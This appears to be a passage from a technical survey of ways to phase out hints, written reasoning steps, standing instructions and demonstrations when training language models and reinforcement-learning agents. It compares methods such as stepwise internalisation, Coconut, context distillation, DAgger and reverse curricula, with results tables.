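During the first 50 steps, the student failed most types of task. The teacher wrote full procedures for heating objects, examining them under a lamp and moving two of them, and the advice appeared more and more often. As the student improved between steps 50 and 80, the teacher deleted the broad procedures and kept only a reminder to heat the object named in the task. The average share of groups with advice fell almost to zero.

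From step 80 to step 150, the teacher brought back help for the remaining mistakes, adding reminders to use the lamp's exact name and to leave the first of two objects where it was. It showed the two-object advice more often because those tasks were still difficult. The late advice was much narrower than the early procedures and addressed errors the student had rarely got far enough to make at the beginning.

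Zhang and colleagues tested whether these revisions helped when they were made. At several points between steps 20 and 80, they made three copies of the student and trained each for another 20 steps, one with the revised advice, one with the previous advice and one with none. The copy with the revised advice did best every time. The test stopped at step 80, so it doesn't show whether the late return of help was worthwhile. At the end of training, the student succeeded on 91.7% of tasks with two objects, against 76.4% for the baseline. The late help may have contributed, but the earlier advice could account for some or all of that gain.

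In maths, the teacher changed the length of each problem's hint. The average hint rose from 28.7% to 33.7% of the solution in the first 100 steps, then fell to 26.7% by the end of training. QuestA also finished with a quarter of each solution in the prompt, so neither method fully withdrew its hints.

At step 100, the teacher moved hints in both directions:

| Results on a problem | Current hint | Change |
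|---|---|---:|
| Every attempt failed | Up to 25% of the solution | +20 points |
| Every attempt failed | 26% to 49% | +10 points |
| Mixed, with more than half correct | Any | −5 points |
| Every attempt succeeded | Any | −10 points |

The teacher raised the hints for 117 problems from 25% to 50% of the solution. Ten steps later, it reported that the student no longer failed every attempt on 86 of them. For problems the student always solved, cutting the hint by about ten percentage points was mostly safe. Larger cuts to long hints sometimes made every attempt fail again. Over the next three reviews, the number of problems without a hint rose from 130 to 303.

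Between step 100 and those reviews, the average hint length fell only from 33.7% to 33.3%, although hundreds of individual hints became longer or shorter. Developers who can adjust hints for each problem or type of task therefore don't need to withdraw them all at the same time.

### A worked schedule for one type of task

Zhang and colleagues published a detailed record of one review for heating tasks, from a separate household run. The table gives the training success rates at that review and at the reviews before and after it.

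| Review | With advice | Without advice | What followed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Step 20 | 18% | 4% | Advice in 45% of groups |
| Step 30 | 27% | 3% | New advice, in 50% of groups |
| Step 40 | 51% | 16% | Advice still in use |

At step 30, the teacher read four failed attempts. The student kept going to the coffee machine or the stove and never tried the microwave. The teacher wrote new advice that ruled out both and sent the student to the microwave. On 30 held-out tasks, the student succeeded 6.7% of the time alone, 30% with the old advice and 40% with the new, so the new advice went into use. The teacher removed it four reviews later, when it no longer helped.

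Not all of the improvement came from the new advice. On the held-out tasks, unaided success at heating rose from 6.2% to 16.7% by the next review. Unaided success at cleaning rose from 21.6% to 47.4% over the same ten steps, although the advice for cleaning hadn't changed.

The measurements were also rough. With the old advice, the same student scored 55% on one set of 20 heating tasks and 30% on the set of 30. In the same review, the teacher rejected new advice for moving two objects because the student scored 10% with it and 13.3% without it, a difference of one task in 30.

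The record has no later success rates for heating, so the next table continues from step 40 with invented figures. Each review uses 30 held-out tasks. The developer gives advice to at most half of the groups, starts reducing it once unaided success passes 50%, and keeps testing with and without advice after removing it.

| Review | With advice | Without advice | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Step 50 | 67% | 37% | Keep advice in 50% of groups |
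| Step 60 | 80% | 53% | Reduce to 25% |
| Step 70 | 83% | 67% | Reduce to 10% |
| Step 80 | 83% | 80% | Remove |
| Step 90 | 87% | 60% | Restore to 25% |
| Step 100 | 90% | 77% | Keep at 25% |
| Step 110 | 90% | 87% | Reduce to 10% and check again |
| Step 120 | 93% | 90% | Remove |
| Step 130 | 93% | 93% | Leave it out |

At step 50, the advice clearly helps and the model still fails most tasks without it, so the developer has no reason to reduce it. By step 60, the model succeeds alone more than half the time and can learn from its unaided attempts. The developer then shows the advice less often but keeps the wording the same, which makes it easier to tell what caused any later drop in performance.

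Removing the advice at step 80 is a mistake. The two success rates differ by only one task, but it is easy to miss a real gap with only 30 tasks. If the true rates were 85% and 70%, the results would still differ by one task or less about one time in six. With 200 tasks, a gap that small in percentage points would appear about one time in 500. A developer with few held-out tasks should therefore wait for a second review that agrees with the first, as at steps 110 and 120.

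The sign that advice was removed too early at step 90 is that unaided success has dropped while success with advice has held up. The model can still do the tasks, but not yet reliably alone. If both rates have dropped, something else is probably wrong with the training, and restoring the advice might not fix it. Another warning sign is a rise in the number of tasks the model fails on every attempt. Li and colleagues observed that, by the end of reinforcement learning, models tend to solve a problem either reliably or not at all, so a model that starts failing a task on every attempt may keep failing it unless the advice is restored.

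Now suppose the developer had left the advice in every group, and by step 100 the model scored 95% with it and 26% without it, close to the heating results for SKILL0's model with constant advice. The signs of late removal are that success without advice stays flat while success with advice rises, and that every attempt succeeds in more and more of the groups with advice. The developer should then add practice without advice before removing it completely, since the model would otherwise go back to failing most of its attempts.

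## Removing written reasoning steps and standing instructions

Developers can gradually remove written reasoning steps and standing instructions during training, as they do with hints. Or they can let one copy of the model keep the text and train another copy to give the same output without it.

### Deleting written steps a few tokens at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced stepwise internalisation. The model first learns to write out its full reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before each answer. Training then removes tokens from the beginning of the reasoning, a few at a time, until the model answers directly.

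To multiply 12 by 34, for example, the model first learns to write 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30), then their sum, 408. Over the next stages, the training text loses the 48 and then the 360, one digit at a time. Each stage minimises:

loss = −log P(remaining working and answer | question)

The deleted digits no longer count towards the loss, but the model still needs the information in them to answer correctly. It has to compute that information in its hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to predict each token.

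The table gives the share of correct answers for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | Writes full working | Trained on answers only | Stepwise internalisation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

With nine-digit numbers, the model answered 11 times as fast as one that wrote out its working. It needed the written steps to learn, since training on answers alone failed completely, but it no longer needed them afterwards.

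The method worked less well on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Mistral 7B solved 68% with written steps, 38% after training on answers only, and 51% after stepwise internalisation. For Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 74%, 28% and 31%, so it kept almost none of the benefit of written steps.

### How fast the steps can go

Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens of the written working per epoch (one pass through the training data). The working for a seven-digit multiplication has about 148 tokens, so deleting all of it takes about 19 epochs. When they deleted 16 tokens per epoch, the model never learned the task.

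Even the slower schedule was unstable. Accuracy on seven-digit numbers fell to zero during training before recovering. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, but one model learned to multiply without written steps and the other did not. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model needs its written steps.

Two measures helped the model recover from these drops:

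- **Resetting the optimiser.** The program that adjusts the weights uses statistics from earlier updates to decide how large each change should be. These statistics become misleading when the training text changes, so the researchers cleared them at every deletion.
- **Removal smoothing.** About 2% of the time, the program deleted at least one token more than the schedule required. The model therefore had a little practice at the next stage before it began.

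When the researchers left out either measure, accuracy fell to zero and did not fully recover. Removal smoothing is a limited form of mixing, since the model sometimes practises with less help than it still gets in most of its training.

Deleting the written reasoning steps from the end also gave much worse results than deleting them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can compute early steps while it reads the question, but has only a few tokens in which to compute late steps, which depend on earlier ones. This explanation is specific to language models, so the result offers little guidance on whether to remove the first or last steps of a worked example for students.

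Developers can also remove only some of the written reasoning steps. GPT-2 Small could not learn to do 11-digit multiplication without any written steps, but with some of them removed it was still right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as with all of them.

### Replacing written steps with internal states

Deleting written steps also removes the computation a model does while writing them. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method meant to keep that computation without the words. Normally, a model turns its last hidden state into a token and reads that token as its next input. With Coconut, the model uses the hidden state itself as the next input.

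Coconut introduces these internal states in stages. The model first learns to write all its steps. In the next stage, one or two internal states replace the first written step, and each later stage replaces the next step in the same way. The loss covers only the remaining text, so training pushes the internal states to help predict that text without requiring them to reproduce the steps they replaced.

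Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must use statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" to determine which of two categories something belongs to.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
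| Same stages, no internal states | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Without stages, the model did no better than one trained on answers alone. The last row separates the effect of the stages from that of the internal states. On the logic puzzles, gradually removing the text produced nearly all the improvement. On the maths problems, the internal states added 12.5 points, which suggests that arithmetic needs the extra computation.

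In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) explain both patterns mathematically. They prove, for a simplified version of the process, that training without stages fails because the model's first internal states look nothing like those of valid reasoning. The stages give the model a path from those first states to valid reasoning.

Their explanation for the weaker arithmetic is that writing a token corrects small errors. Suppose a model's hidden state is slightly off but "48" is still the most likely next number. Writing 48 removes the error, while passing on the hidden state carries it into the next step. When each step neither shrinks nor magnifies earlier errors, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

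Zou and colleagues also argue that internal states help with logic puzzles because they can represent several possible routes at once. Hao and colleagues found signs of this in Coconut, but it can't be the main reason for Coconut's high score, because the model trained in stages without internal states did almost as well.

### Accuracy and instability in later methods

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Coconut's training can collapse as the number of internal states grows. Accuracy generally improved from one state to four, then fell to 12.5% with five. In the failed model, the states had become nearly identical. They still contained numbers but had lost almost all information about whether to add, subtract or multiply.

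Wei and colleagues addressed this problem by training a second model to reconstruct each written step from the internal state that replaced it, which forces the states to hold different information. Developers can discard the second model after training. They also applied this approach to CODI, a method without stages. CODI trains one model both to write its reasoning and to answer from a fixed number of internal states. It also makes the model's hidden state just before the answer similar in both cases.

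| Training | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.7% |
| Answers only | 19.1% | 28.8% | 39.5% |
| Stepwise internalisation | 30.1% | 19.0% | – |
| Coconut | 36.6% | 33.2% | – |
| Coconut with reconstruction | 44.8% | 42.2% | – |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| CODI with reconstruction | 42.6% | 56.1% | 64.1% |

On GSM8K, the best silent version of GPT-2 scored slightly higher than the version that wrote out its reasoning, but the best silent version of Llama 8B scored 7.6 points lower. Llama 1B did worse with stepwise internalisation than when it was never shown any reasoning. Wei and colleagues cite earlier reports that staged training makes larger models forget what they already know, and they chose CODI for those models because it changes them less.

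Internal states can also worsen the performance of larger models. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% without internal states and 45.3% with poorly constructed ones.

### What people can no longer check

When a model writes out its reasoning, a reader may be able to find the mistake behind a wrong answer. Stepwise internalisation and Coconut remove that written record, so the reader sees only the answer.

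Accuracy scores may not reveal how removing written reasoning changes a model. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, edited one link in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other answer became correct. They counted how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched to the new answer. A GPT-2 model that wrote its reasoning switched 72.5% of the time. The Coconut model switched 16.6% of the time, although it was more accurate on the original puzzles.

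The change happened during training, as internal states replaced the second and third written steps. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When Jin and colleagues postponed the third replacement by six epochs, the sharp fall also came six epochs later, which is good evidence that removing the written step caused the fall.

Two changes to training together raised the share of answers that followed the edit from 10% to 28%. The researchers trained each internal state to predict the start of the conclusion that the deleted step had reached, and they mixed in examples from earlier stages that still had written steps. The share reached 56% when the model used only two internal states and wrote the rest of its reasoning, but this was still lower than the share for the model that wrote all of its reasoning.

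These results come mainly from one small model and one type of puzzle. On maths problems with open-ended answers, changing Coconut's internal states altered more of its answers as training went on, so the states don't always lose their influence. Wei and colleagues' second model can also translate internal states into readable steps. That offers a partial record, but a plausible translation doesn't prove the model used those steps to reach its answer.

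### Learning to behave as if the prompt were there

Context distillation trains a model to respond without a standing instruction as it would with one. In the version described in *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), two copies of a model start with the same weights. The teacher copy receives the instruction and the task, while the student copy receives only the task. Training adjusts the student until its output probabilities match the teacher's.

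If c is the instruction and x is a task, training minimises the average over tasks of:

D(P_teacher(· | c, x) ‖ P_student(· | x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For possible outputs y, it is:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

Suppose the instruction is to write formally, and the model can open a letter with either "Dear" or "Hi". With the instruction, the teacher chooses "Dear" 90% of the time. Without it, the student chooses each opening half the time. The divergence is:

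0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

If training raises the student's probability of "Dear" to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero at 90%, when the student behaves as if the instruction were present. Real training makes this comparison for each token of an answer, so the student gets much more detailed feedback than a single reward for the whole attempt would give.

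Snell and colleagues tested the method on ten language tasks with an 11-billion-parameter model, scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers. The student scored 9.0 before training, when it had no way of knowing what each task was, and 34.7 afterwards. The teacher scored 43.4, so the student closed about three-quarters of the gap while using one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

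A student can also learn to apply an instruction at the wrong time. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the instructions for four tasks with numbers. The student did a task correctly 68% of the time when given its number, but still did that task correctly 61% of the time when given the number for a different task. It had learned to recognise each task from the type of text, such as a film review, and to ignore the number. After the researchers paired every number with every type of text, the student did the original task correctly only 16% of the time when given the wrong number, and 70% of the time when given the right one.

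A model that has absorbed an instruction for medical questions may also apply it to other subjects. Developers who remove an instruction therefore need to test both whether the behaviour appears and where.

### Practising on the student's own answers

In Snell and colleagues' version, the teacher writes the answers that the student learns to match. The weakness, as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains, is that a student working alone may start an answer in a way the teacher never would, and it hasn't been trained to continue from there.

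On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer without the instruction. The teacher, with the instruction in its prompt, then computes its own probabilities at each token of that answer. When the student and teacher are the same model, this is called on-policy self-distillation.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, also reverse the divergence:

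D(P_student(· | x) ‖ P_teacher(· | c, x))

In the letter example, the reversed divergence starts at 0.51 and also reaches zero when the probabilities match. The direction matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. The original divergence mainly penalises the student for leaving out text the teacher might write, while the reversed one penalises it for writing text the teacher wouldn't.

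Ye and colleagues trained models to answer medical questions without a prompt that had been optimised for the task.

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Learns from teacher's answers | Learns from own answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The last two columns give scores without the prompt. Training took only 50 updates of 128 answers each. On-policy training was better for all three models here, though the two methods tied for Llama 3B at classifying harmful text. The students also beat the prompted model they were copying, so the scores must reflect more than how much of the prompt they absorbed.

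Learning from its own answers also did less damage to the model's other abilities. When Ye and colleagues distilled advice for a simple grid game into a small model, the model's score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 67.3% to 65.1% when it learned from the teacher's answers, but only to 67.1% when it learned from its own.

Self-distillation works less well when the model can't do the task even with help. Lin and colleagues report results for a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

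| Training | Household tasks | Online shop |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 32.8% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with self-distillation | 80.4% | 76.5% |

The likely reason is that a teacher with the same weights as a poor student has few good actions to pass on, whatever its prompt contains. GRPO can improve on the teacher because it rewards success in the task itself.

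### Copying only the actions that helped

*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a more selective form of copying. The model first practises without skills, using GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same situation. It then writes short skills based on its own successful attempts. The program runs each task with and without these skills and keeps only those that raise the average reward.

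In the last phase, the model learns to take the skill-guided actions without seeing the skill. An action has to pass three tests before the program copies it:

1. The skills raised the average reward on that task.
2. The action itself contributed more than average to success.
3. The text is an action the model carried out, such as clicking a product, and not part of its written reasoning.

Training gives more weight to actions that contributed more. Leaving out the reasoning should also keep the model from citing skills it no longer has, a mistake Liu and colleagues' models made.

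The results on WebShop show the difference between deleting skills and transferring them:

| Model | Success |
|---|---:|
| Trained without skills (GiGPO) | 72.8% |
| Trained with skills, tested with them | 80.5% |
| Same model, skills deleted | 71.9% |
| After the copying phase, no skills | 81.3% |

When the researchers deleted the skills, the model did slightly worse than one that had never had them. After the copying phase, it did as well without skills as it had with them. Ordinary reinforcement learning continued during that phase and may account for some of the recovery. The ablations also don't include a version that copies every action, so they don't measure how much the three tests contributed.

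### Giving more credit for success without the skill

SKILLC, Lin and colleagues' method, changes how much the model learns from each attempt rather than copying anything. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, four with a skill and four without, and succeeds three times with the skill and once without it. Plain GRPO would give all four successes the same credit, although the unaided success is the kind developers want more of.

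SKILLC adds a score that compares each attempt only with others made under the same condition. It then adds the gap in success rates, here 0.5, to the scores of unaided attempts and subtracts it from the scores of attempts made with the skill. If these eight attempts were the whole batch, an unaided success would count for about 1.9 and a success with the skill for about 1.0. The adjustment shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

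On the household tasks, the model succeeded 90.6% of the time without skills, averaged over five runs. Its success rate fell to 87.3% when the researchers stopped pairing attempts with and without the skill, and to 88.4% when they compared all attempts with a single average. The full method took about 30% more computation than GRPO.

Skills may not have been necessary for that result. In the same comparison, GiGPO scored 90.8% on the household tasks without using skills. In the online shop it scored 72.8%, just below SKILLC's 74.0%. Better feedback on individual actions can apparently improve a model about as much as skills that developers then have to remove.

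### Choosing between fading and direct transfer

Context distillation, CODI and SIRI all transfer behaviour directly from a model with support to one without it. Fading doesn't provide supported behaviour to match, so the model has to find its own way to succeed with less support. SKILLC is closer to fading because it provides the skill less often as the model improves.

| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | How it can fail |
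|---|---|---|---|
| Fading written steps | Training examples with full working | Many stages of training | Accuracy collapses and doesn't recover |
| Context distillation | A model that does well with the prompt | A teacher's probabilities for every answer | The student copies the teacher's mistakes or responds to the wrong cue |
| SIRI | Enough early successes to write useful skills | A warm-up phase and paired attempts | A weak model writes poor skills |
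| SKILLC | Ready-made skills and a measurable gap | About 30% more computation than GRPO | It retires a skill too early when the gap is hard to measure |

Neither direct transfer nor staged removal is better in every case. On five-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small, stepwise internalisation reached 95% accuracy, while an earlier method that transferred a teacher's hidden states reached 10%. On Llama 1B, CODI's direct transfer beat both staged methods by a wide margin.

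Results with skills also depend on the task. Lin and colleagues' comparison includes SKILL0, which gradually removes its skills on a schedule, and several combinations of self-distillation with reinforcement learning. The best combination matched SKILL0 on the household tasks, at 85.9%, and beat it in the online shop, 82.8% to 70.9%.

A developer benefits most from first checking how well the model does with the support in place. If it already does well, context distillation usually requires less training, because the model only has to reproduce behaviour it already has. If it still fails most tasks, it has little behaviour worth copying and needs rewarded practice before or alongside any distillation.

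## Removing demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of a good answer from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, which are nearly always right. Once the demonstrations stop, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. A model can therefore imitate almost perfectly in training and still perform badly when it generates answers on its own.

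### How small errors grow

Suppose a model has to write the same digit, 0 or 1, a hundred times by copying the previous digit, and it copies wrongly 1% of the time. In training, the previous digit always comes from a correct sequence, so the model makes one error per hundred digits on average. When it works alone, it copies its own output, so one error makes every later digit wrong until another error switches them back.

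If ε is the rate of copying errors, the chance that digit number t is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2. Adding this up over a sequence of T digits gives:

expected mistakes = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote this formula from earlier work by Kääriäinen. With an error rate of 1%, it gives these results:

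| Digits | Mistakes when the previous digit is always correct | Mistakes working alone | Worst-case limit, T²ε |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 digits nearly quadruples the mistakes. The last column comes from a general bound for plain imitation. Let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps:

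cost of learner ≤ cost of demonstrator + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the learner's T chances to make a mistake, and the other from the fact that each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. This is the worst case, and a learner that can recover quickly loses much less.

Students in the worked-example experiments were partly protected from this problem because they saw the correct step after each attempt and could continue from there.

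### Correcting the learner's own attempts

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It has three steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to imitate it.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert records what it would have done in each situation.
3. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the program returns to step 2.

The expert therefore gives up control long before it stops giving answers. Under certain assumptions, the extra cost now grows in proportion to the length of the task:

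cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any one policy (a rule for choosing actions) could achieve on the situations collected in training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds about one mistake plus the constant, rather than up to 100.

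If a single mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for plain imitation. The bound also requires that the learner be able to imitate the expert in the new situations, and that the expert stay available for a number of rounds that grows with the length of the task.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. The learner imitated a human's steering from the game's images. Plain imitation didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were very similar and taught the learner little about recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed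 Mario standing right next to an obstacle.

The Mario experiment also compared ways of handing over control. When the expert controlled only the first round, Mario covered an average of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. When the expert also chose some actions in later rounds, with its share halving each time, the average was 3,030. Cutting the share by only 10% each round made learning much slower. Gradual handover therefore brought little benefit while the expert kept correcting the learner.

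On-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models. Ye and colleagues' results with it fit the theory, although their scores don't show how much of the gain came from preventing errors from growing.

### Mixing in the model's own words

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried a remedy that needs no expert. For each token, the program randomly gives the model either the true previous token or one the model generated. The share of true tokens starts high and falls on a fixed schedule.

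The method raised the score from 89.5 to 92.1 on one measure of overlap with human image captions. A model that lost support too early, reading only its own tokens from the start, scored 49.7.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that the method changes what the model reads without changing the target. Suppose half of all captions are "red bus" and half are "green tree". If the true caption is "red bus" but the model has written "green", training still pushes it to write "bus" next. If the model always reads its own words, the best solution under this objective is to choose the second word while ignoring the first.

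Huszár suggested that the method worked in practice because training stopped before reaching that solution. DAgger avoids the problem because the expert can supply the word that should follow "green", which a fixed set of demonstrations can't do.

### A teacher whose influence shrinks

Developers can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning and phase out the imitation. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that play 3D games. The student makes its own attempts, and a trained teacher gives the probabilities of the actions it would take in the same situations. Training minimises:

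loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × H(teacher, student)

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts.

The researchers trained a large student on 30 tasks with a smaller, weaker teacher. The teacher scored 39.7 on a scale where 100 is human performance. The table shows the student's scores at two points in training, with training length measured in frames (single images of the game).

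| Weight on imitation | After 1 billion frames | After 10 billion frames |
|---|---:|---:|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 by 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 by 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |

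A permanent teacher kept the student close to the teacher's own level. Two of the slower schedules for withdrawing the teacher left the student slightly worse off than having no teacher at all. After 1 billion frames, all the students with a teacher scored within about two points of each other, so their scores at that stage could not be used to predict which schedules would fail.

Schmitt and colleagues also let the imitation weight adapt. They trained a group of students in parallel and regularly copied the network weights and settings of those doing best. The imitation weight fell almost to zero by about 2 billion frames, and the final score was 56.9. Three of the fixed schedules did better, but a developer would have had to try several to find them.

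Lin and colleagues tested a combination of GRPO and self-distillation on language models. It has the same two-part form, and it also did better than GRPO alone.

### Handing over earlier and earlier

In jump-start reinforcement learning, a guide performs the opening steps of a task and the learner finishes it. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the guide does nearly everything at first. The method applies adaptive fading to actions by stopping the guide earlier each time the combined performance passes a threshold, until the learner performs the whole task.

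Removing a demonstration gradually, starting from its last step, can save a lot of practice. Suppose a combination lock has ten steps with two buttons at each, and only the full correct sequence opens it. A learner that presses buttons at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If a guide gets the first nine steps right, the learner finds the last button in about two attempts. The guide then does eight steps, then seven, and so on, and the learner masters the whole sequence in about 20 attempts.

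Uchendu and colleagues prove more generally that simple random exploration can need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a guide reduces this to polynomial growth. The proof assumes that the guide reaches the situations an ideal policy would visit, even if it acts poorly in them. If it doesn't, for example because it stands still in a maze, learning could be even slower than with random exploration.

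The researchers also tested a version in which the guide acts for a random number of steps in each attempt. The comparison resembles the one between tapering and mixing hints, because the random version gives the learner long stretches of the task from the start of training.

A simulated robot arm had to pick up a specified object. With 2,000 demonstrations to train the guide, the ordered version succeeded 52% of the time and the random version 57%. With 20 demonstrations, the rates were 54% and 53%. The ordered version learned faster early on, but the order made little difference to the final success rate.

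Gradual handover mattered more when a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze. With 100,000 recorded steps to learn from, the versions with and without gradual handover scored 93.7 and 92.1 in the smallest maze, but 36.3 and 17.7 in the largest. The same algorithm without a guide scored 2.6 in the largest maze. Results there varied widely between runs, but they suggest that gradual handover is more useful on long tasks.

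A learner can also start as a copy of the demonstrator, without a guide. Uchendu and colleagues show how this can fail in methods that use a critic, a second network that predicts future rewards. When they paired a trained policy with an untrained critic, the critic's poor predictions misdirected the updates and the policy lost its skill. GRPO avoids this failure because it compares attempts with each other instead of using a critic.

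### Moving the start back from the goal

A reverse curriculum needs no guide, because it starts the learner near the goal and then moves the starting point further away. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the idea to an early method called "learning from easy missions". *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) automated the choice of starting points. Its method finds new ones by taking random steps away from the goal, and concentrates on those where the learner can make progress but the task isn't too easy. GRPO, for much the same reason, needs hints that let the model make progress without making the task too easy.

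The starting points can also come from demonstrations, as in *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019). But automatically generated starting points can be unrepresentative. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) write in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that the learner may then do well only from those points, or the curriculum may move back too slowly. They train several learners at once and regularly swap the learners' critics.

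Moving the starting point is easy with a written solution, because the program only has to put the earlier steps in the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced R3, which applies this idea to language models. The model first completes solutions from near the end, then from earlier and earlier points.

R3 rewards only the final answer but aims to provide the benefits of feedback on every step. For example, if a model usually succeeds when given the first four steps but usually fails when given only three, the fourth step is probably the difficult one, even though nobody has marked it. AutoScaffold, by Zhang and colleagues, is a similar recent method, but its teacher model can move a problem's starting point in either direction.

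A reverse curriculum follows the same order as backward fading in worked examples, where students first supply the last step, then the last two, and so on. The case for this order is stronger in reinforcement learning, because when the only reward comes at the end, a learner that can't finish the task gets no feedback on its early steps. Students who see the correct answer after every step can start anywhere, which may be one reason studies disagree about the best order for them.

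Forward fading also has a counterpart in forward training, an older method that Ross and colleagues describe. The learner masters the first step, then the second from wherever its own first step led, and so on to the end. This works because an expert supplies the right action at every step. Whether to start at the beginning or the end therefore depends partly on whether the learner gets feedback along the way.

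### Fine-tuning language models on solutions

Language model developers often have complete solutions from people or stronger models. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* compared ordinary GRPO with two methods that use such solutions. The training set had 15,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. One method fine-tuned the model to imitate the solutions. The other, LUFFY (2025), replaced one of the model's attempts in each GRPO group with DeepSeek-R1's solution.

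The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks. The last column covers two benchmarks of science and other knowledge.

| Training | Llama 3B, maths | Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Qwen3 4B, maths | Qwen3 4B, general |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.2 | 23.2 | 41.5 | 41.0 |
| LUFFY | 14.7 | 41.7 | 60.6 | 39.3 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 | 68.7 | 64.5 |

Fine-tuning made all three models much worse than they had been before any training. LUFFY helped only Qwen2.5, where it did slightly better than GRPO. LUFFY lowered Qwen3's maths score by 5.2 points and its general score by 25, even though the training was on maths.

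The researchers attribute LUFFY's problems to a mismatch between DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the way each model writes. The length of Llama's answers varied erratically during training, and Qwen3's rewards started very low.

The fine-tuned models had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so their scores don't show whether it could have repaired the damage. Every model was also limited to about 8,000 tokens per answer. A model that has learned to write at length like DeepSeek-R1 may reach this limit before it answers, and the scores don't separate unfinished answers from wrong ones. The growth of small errors could also have contributed, but this comparison can't show how much.

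### Why imitation can hinder later learning

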